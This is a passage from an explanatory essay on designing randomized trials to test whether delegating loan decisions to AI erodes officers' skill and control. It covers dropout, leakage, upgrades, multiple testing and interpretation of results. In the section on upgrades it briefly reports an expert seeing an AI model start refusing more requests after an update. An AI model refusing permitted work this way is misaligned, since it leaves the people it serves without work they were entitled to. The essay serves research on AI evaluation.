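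The danger in the no-system arm is that officers will use their own chatbots. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of this kind. The experts suggested laptops with restricted internet access and an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. In the full-delegation arm, officers could still influence a decision by changing what they enter about an applicant, as Poland's job-centre clerks could, so the researchers should check a sample of entries against the original documents.

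### Refusal and dropout

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that a comparison group without AI can be hard to run. In early 2025 it had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August it began a second experiment with 57 programmers, who submitted tasks and then learnt which ones they had to do without AI. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed had not submitted some tasks for the same reason, and one programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

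The second experiment suggested that AI now saved time, but METR considered the result unreliable because the tasks and people that benefited most were probably missing from the sample. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

Loan officers in the hypothetical trial can't hold back tasks, because applications reach them in every arm. But they can resign, transfer or skip the final test. Suppose 20% leave the full-delegation arm and 5% leave the no-system arm, and those who leave would have scored one standard deviation higher than those who stay. The difference in departures alone would make full delegation look 0.15 standard deviations worse than no system, almost as large as the effect the trial is designed to detect.

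To limit dropout, the bank should have branches agree before the lottery to accept whichever of the four arrangements they draw, and promise the no-system branches access afterwards. It should also pay officers to take the final tests, even if they have left. The researchers can then report how much the result would change under different assumptions about anyone still missing from the data.

### Contact between arms

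Assigning whole branches keeps officers who have the system from sharing it with colleagues in the no-system group, but it nearly doubles the sample, from 393 to 767 per arm. Assigning individual officers would allow some sharing. If a share c of the no-system group uses the system anyway, the measured effect shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size, and the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − c)². Individual assignment would therefore need fewer people as long as c stayed below about 28%.

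Randomizing individual officers would still underestimate the loss. With 25% leakage, a true loss of 0.20 would appear as 0.15 however many officers took part, and a true loss of 0.12 would appear as 0.09, which might be dismissed as too small to matter. Assigning whole branches is worth the expense for a trial that may conclude that delegation does no harm. The bank should also avoid moving staff between branches during the year, and the researchers should record any moves that happen.

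### Upgrades and novelty

Software can change during a trial without anyone telling the researchers. Paskov and colleagues interviewed an expert who had seen an AI model start refusing more requests after an update. If an upgrade reached every branch on the same day, the comparison with the no-system arm would still be fair, but the trial would measure the effect of a changing system. An upgrade that reached some branches before others could bias the result.

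The bank can ask the supplier to keep one version available for the whole year, but by the end the trial would describe a system that few people still use. A better solution is to randomize the upgrade, giving it in month 6 to half of the branches in each arm that has the system. If better systems deepen the losses, as the erosion claim implies, the upgraded branches should end up with lower capacity and less effective control. With 39 branches in an arm, this comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, so a null result would be weak evidence against the claim. Running the same few hundred files through the system every month would reveal any changes the supplier didn't announce.

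People also behave differently when something is new. Officers may check a new system carefully in the first month and hardly at all by the tenth, or enjoy using it until the novelty wears off. The researchers therefore measure in months 3, 6 and 12 and base their conclusions on the last measurement. Officers without the system may feel left out and become discouraged, or work harder to prove they don't need it. Giving them a redesigned screen with the same layout but no AI would reduce the contrast between the arms, although officers would still know which arm they were in.

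### Many outcomes

If delegation had no effect, four independent tests would have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing all four outcomes in each of the three arms with a system would raise that chance to 46%. Each hypothesis therefore compares only one pair of arms, chosen in advance.

The *Holm correction* limits the remaining risk. The researchers rank the p-values, each the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect. With four tests, they multiply the smallest p-value by four, the next by three, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. Zhu and colleagues applied the same correction to three comparisons. Access to the delegate seemed to increase groups' total gains (p = 0.033), but the correction raised the p-value to 0.10. Their no-AI group also came from an earlier experiment, so differences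 between the experiments, as well as chance, could also explain the result.

The loan trial would need 55 branches per arm instead of 39 to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.20 under the strictest of the four thresholds. Even with 80% power for each outcome, a single trial has only a 41% chance of detecting all four losses if they are real and independent. If a trial detects only two of the four, the other two may still be real.

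### When to stagger the rollout

If the bank has already decided to give every branch the system, it could introduce it in waves and compare branches that have it with those still waiting. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that this approach is neglected and fairly cheap, because companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once anyway. A staggered rollout is also the better choice if no branch would agree to go without the system permanently, or if the bank has too few branches for four separate arms.

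It requires stronger assumptions:

- The order of the waves has nothing to do with how the branches would have performed. A lottery ensures this, but a manager who starts with the best branches does not.
- Other changes over time, such as a rise in interest rates, affect early and late branches equally.
- Waiting branches don't change in anticipation, for example by no longer training new officers.
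- Early branches don't pass the system or its advice on to branches that are still waiting.

In a staggered rollout, the last wave of branches should not get the system until officers in the first wave have used it for a year and taken the unaided test. If waves start in months 0, 3, 6 and 9, every branch has the system after nine months, so there are no officers without it to compare with those who have used it for a year. A staggered rollout also compares only one arrangement with none, unless a second lottery decides which branches in each wave get advice, a veto or full delegation.

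### How to read the results

The researchers should write down what different results would mean before they see any:

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Capacity falls, and only the branches that retrain recover | Officers lost skill but can regain it, so the bank can reverse the delegation if it has time to train them |
| Capacity falls, and recovers with or without retraining | Officers had a temporary slump |
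| Felt control rises while effective control falls | Officers feel in charge of decisions that they correct less often, and a satisfaction survey would miss the loss |
| Capacity falls after full delegation but not after advice | Giving up the decision does the damage, rather than using the system |
| Capacity falls, but officers take decisions back when the system gets worse | Agency has moved to a higher level, at least for this task |
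| Decision quality rises, and the data rule out a meaningful loss in all four senses | The erosion claim fails for these officers over one year |
| Decision quality rises, and no loss is statistically significant, but the data don't rule one out | The question remains open |

The last two results would look much the same in a press release, because quality rises in both and nothing else appears to change. They differ only in the width of their confidence intervals.

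Officers who recover after a month of retraining could be ready for a bank's planned change of supplier next year, but not for an overnight system failure. The researchers should therefore report how long recovery took and what it cost.

Researchers should also limit their conclusion to what the trial tested, rather than claim that AI erodes agency in general. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating the people, task, effect size, comparison and period. For example, a trial might find that a year of holding a veto over the system's decisions reduced the share of correct decisions among loan officers at one bank by 30 percentage points on files with planted errors, compared with working without the system.

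### One set of results, two verdicts

Even a perfect trial doesn't tell the bank what to do. Suppose it produces these results:

| | No system | Advice | Veto | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions per 100 applications | 82 | 86 | 88 | 89 |
| Score on the unaided test in month 13 | 82 | 81 | 78 | 76 |
| Correct decisions per 100 files on which the system is wrong | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

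Full delegation is the most efficient option because it gets the most decisions right and probably takes the least of officers' time. The skill officers lose hardly changes this. If the system is down 5% of the time, full delegation still produces 88.4 correct decisions per hundred, compared with 87.5 for the veto and 85.8 for advice.

Another criterion is to set a minimum level of agency and choose the most efficient arrangement that meets it. Suppose officers working unaided must score no more than 2 points below the no-system group, and must get at least 45 of every 100 decisions right when the system is wrong. Full delegation and the veto fail both conditions, while advice meets both. The bank should therefore choose advice, even though full delegation gets three more decisions right per hundred applications.

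Both sides can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether three more correct decisions can compensate for the loss of skill and control. Counting the value of control would bring the two criteria closer, because advice would also win on efficiency if the officers valued keeping 100 decisions more than the bank valued three extra correct ones. A floor, however, would apply regardless of how much the officers valued control.

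A floor also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. With 39 branches per arm and a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error is about 1.1 points. The measured loss with advice is 1 point, so the true loss could be as large as 2.1 points, just beyond the limit. On these data, advice fails if the bank has to prove that an arrangement is safe but passes if critics have to prove that it is harmful, so the bank should decide who carries the burden of proof when it sets the floor.

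### Beyond one bank and one year

All the officers in the trial learnt to judge loans before the system arrived. The people most at risk may be future officers, who may never learn if they start with full delegation. A lending career may last 40 years, so a year is too short to see how they would perform as senior lenders.

A trial inside one bank also leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, so if the bank's loan officers lose their skill, it can hire from a rival whose officers still decide for themselves. It couldn't do this if every bank delegated, and the courses that train loan officers might close for lack of students. Comparing branches can't reveal these losses, because they would affect all the branches equally.

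The comparison group will change too. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts described this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which the standard of comparison shifts too gradually for anyone to notice. Suppose officers without the system score 82 today and those who delegate score 76. In twenty years, when officers have used AI throughout school and at home, both groups might score 74. A new trial would show no loss from delegation, even though both groups had become worse at the task. To detect this, researchers need to keep some of today's test files sealed and give them to later generations of officers, alongside newer files that reflect how lending has changed.

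Schools could provide similar records earlier in life. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes to study AI use in middle school and follow what pupils learn through high school and beyond. Its researchers plan to restrict AI access by group and log requests for help, to estimate how much AI help reaches pupils who aren't supposed to have it. But they can't keep the comparison group away from AI for that long, so the study may compare different amounts and kinds of AI use.

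For a whole economy, the best available evidence may come from comparing regions or countries that adopt similar systems at different times. This requires the same assumptions as a staggered rollout, but they are harder to defend because countries don't adopt technology at random. Outages could supplement these comparisons by serving as unplanned withdrawal tests. If regulators required every bank to report how well its staff decided loans each time a system failed, twenty years of reports could show whether people were becoming less able to take over. Researchers would have to allow for changes in the staff, the loans and the length of the outages.
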